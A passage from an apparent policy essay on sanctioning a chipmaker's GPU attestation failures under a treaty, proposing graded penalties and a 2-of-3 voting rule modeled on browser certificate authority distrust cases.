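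5. **Match the penalty to the failure.** Each penalty should end when the chipmaker proves that it has fixed the problem. Google's experience with Entrust suggests that a promise to fix it isn't enough.

| Failure | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete incident report | Public warning and an outside audit | A complete report |
| A stolen issuing key that NVIDIA reports promptly | Cut-off for that key only | A new key that NVIDIA creates and tests in front of observers |
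| Repeated broken commitments | Cut-off for all new GPUs | Outside tests of the repairs, followed by a year without a serious failure |
| Deliberately false certificates or a stolen root key | Removal of the root | A new root and a vote by the treaty's members |

Even after the most severe penalty, the regulator's verifier could still check the GPUs in its registry. But if NVIDIA had lied, the results would be weak evidence, since NVIDIA also supplies the reference values.

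6. **Agree in advance on who decides.** Each browser maker decides for itself, and the four chose different sanctions for eMudhra. That is tolerable on the web, because a website's owner can satisfy them all by meeting the earliest deadline. But the operator in B can't replace its GPUs whenever one state loses confidence in NVIDIA. A, B and the neutral state could decide on cut-offs and removals by the same 2-of-3 rule as attestation results. C could present evidence but shouldn't vote on its own company.

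If B and the neutral state outvote A, A could still ask for inspections within the agreed monthly limit. If A and the neutral state outvote B, B couldn't require them to accept NVIDIA's certificates, but it could keep trusting the certificates for its own purposes, just as companies can reinstall a root that Chrome has dropped.
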